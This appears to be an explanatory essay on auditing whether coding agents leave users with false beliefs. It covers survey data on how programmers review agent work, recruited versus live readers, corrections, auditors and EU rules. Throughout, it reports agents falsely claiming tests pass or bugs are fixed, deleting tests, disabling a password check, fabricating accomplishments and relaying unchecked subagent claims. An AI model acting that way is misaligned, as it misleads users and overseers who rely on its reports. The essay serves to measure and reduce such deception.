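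Practitioners most commonly said they check the agent's work by manually reviewing its changes (73.9%), and 67.0% said they read its reasoning or logs. But 42.1% of the 107 people who went on to questions about permissions and oversight said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some code and didn't read any of it.

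The 62.6% is not a rate of false belief, because Salerno and colleagues did not compare any respondent's belief with a log. A programmer who distrusts agents in general may still believe a particular report that all tests pass, and another may doubt a report that is accurate. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through personal contacts and social media, and they caution that their interviewees may have misremembered events. The survey suggests some demand for better records, since 57.9% of the 107 respondents wanted audit logs or other lasting information about what the agent had done.

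### Agents that work unattended

When an agent works overnight, nobody is watching it. If a test disappears while the programmer is asleep, an investigator can't ask what the programmer thought at the time. The investigator has to find out who read the agent's report, then ask them what they believe after reading it.

Suppose an agent completes 100 unattended sessions, people open 40 of the reports, and 20 of those readers come away with a false belief. The agent has misled half its readers but induced a false belief in only 20% of sessions. Both figures are useful, but the company could lower the second by writing duller reports that fewer people open, which would leave its customers no better informed.

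The reader may also be another agent. Yang and colleagues note that agents resuming a long task rely on records left by earlier sessions. If one agent wrongly writes that a bug is fixed, a second may repeat this to a programmer who never saw the original report. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission that its model Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. The last session's log might therefore contain an honest summary of a false record, and an investigator would have to trace the claim back to the session where it began.

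### Live users and recruited readers

The company can avoid most of the problems with replies by recruiting programmers and showing them recorded sessions. Nearly all of them will answer, and the investigator can include a comparison group. Live users normally see only the agent's report, so their answers alone give a raw rate of false belief, not a net rate.

But recruited readers don't know the project and won't have to repair the bug. They may read carefully because they are paid to, or carelessly because they have nothing at stake. Recorded sessions can also contain confidential code. Yang and colleagues studied sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs and who may not be typical.

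Recruits can also use a live agent for a task of their own. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) had 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial ones for tasks such as planning a holiday of their choice. Interviewers periodically asked participants what they thought was happening and what they expected to happen next. Comparing such answers with the agent's log would turn this kind of study into a belief audit, and participants would be more personally involved than they are with a recording. But the repeated questions could make people more watchful than they would be at home.

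The best way to find out whether recruits are adequate substitutes for users is to question both groups about the same sessions. If 60% of recruits and 45% of users hold the false belief, the company could subtract 15 points from the recruits' rate, just as it would correct a language model's predictions. The accuracy of this correction depends on how well the users who reply represent all users, so a panel with a high response rate would be a better basis for it than a pop-up question that 2% of users answer.

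### Correcting users and reporting the result

Once the company knows that a programmer is wrong about the bug, it should tell them. It should also tell affected users who didn't reply, because it learned about the deletion from the log, not from their answers. If the agent turned off the password check, the company should warn users without waiting for the audit to end.

Someone should check the facts before the company sends a correction. If it automatically sent one whenever Yang and colleagues' checker flagged a claim, about 9 in 100 corrections would dispute a faithful claim, and the audit could itself induce false beliefs. Corrections also take time. After users challenged an unfaithful claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6 minutes).

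The report should state how many sessions dropped out at each step. The table shows this for an invented audit. The 2% response rate comes from Google, and the 86% of disputed claims that could be settled comes from Yang and colleagues. The other percentages are assumptions.

| Step | Sessions left |
|---|---|
| The company selects sessions at random | 20,000 |
| It still has the log (80%) | 16,000 |
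| The user answers (2%) | 320 |
| The user allows access to the log (50%) | 160 |
| The investigator can establish the truth (86%) | about 138 |

If 30% of the remaining 138 users hold the false belief, the margin of error from chance alone is nearly 8 points either way. That margin doesn't include the difference between these users and everyone else, which could be much larger.

### Who could run an audit, and what the rules require

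The agent's developer has the logs and can contact the users, but it benefits from finding few false beliefs. A company whose employees use the agent may be better placed to ask them. It owns the code, can keep its own logs and can give staff time to reply, although programmers may hesitate to tell their employer that they approved broken work. An outside evaluator would be more independent but would need access to the logs and users.

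Developers already do some related testing. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes results from manipulation tests. These tests are the closest precedent for a belief audit because they measured changes in people's views. Akbulut and colleagues, who describe the method, argue that tests without human participants are not enough, since manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind. But they tested recruited participants and did not measure false beliefs.

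Other developers test what their models say. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding. Outside evaluators have also concentrated on models' conduct. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has documented agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. These results show that readers could be misled, but they don't measure how many were.

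European law addresses manipulation by AI but doesn't require anyone to ask users what they believe. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits some manipulative and deceptive practices, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues explain. A misunderstanding about one deleted test rarely would. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. They can assess it without measuring users' beliefs. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers. These powers make existing duties easier to enforce but don't add a duty to find out what users believe.

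### Routine questions or occasional tests

Routine questioning would cover things that a test before release can't. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because it would be unethical to cause participants real harm, but an audit of live sessions can record serious false beliefs that the agent has already induced. Real sessions are also harder for an agent to recognise as tests. And the problem changes over time. Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate reports by agents made up a growing share of those problems.

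The objections to asking users of deployed agents what they believe are mainly practical. Questions interrupt people and make them warier, and a company that asked every user might get answers from one in fifty and still not know how often its agent causes false beliefs. If the survey found a low rate, advertising it as evidence of honesty could be worse than having no figure.

Unlike surveys of deployed agents' users, tests before release get answers from nearly everyone, can use random assignment to show what the agent's report caused, and let the company fix the problem before it reaches customers. Reviews after an incident are useful because people have a strong motive to establish what happened. But everyone involved already knows the outcome, and a programmer who released broken code has an incentive to say that the agent misled them. Messages written at the time, such as "bug fixed,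 releasing tonight", are better evidence of what the programmer believed. Incident reviews also begin with known damage, so they can't show how often false beliefs occur.

On this evidence, routinely questioning all users isn't worthwhile. A better plan is to check logs automatically wherever customers allow it, test each new version on recruited programmers before release, and keep a small panel of users who have agreed to occasional questions. The panel would mainly show whether the recruits' answers match those of real users. If they match across several versions, the company can question the panel less often. If they don't, it should enlarge the panel and stop relying on the recruits' results until it understands why they differ.
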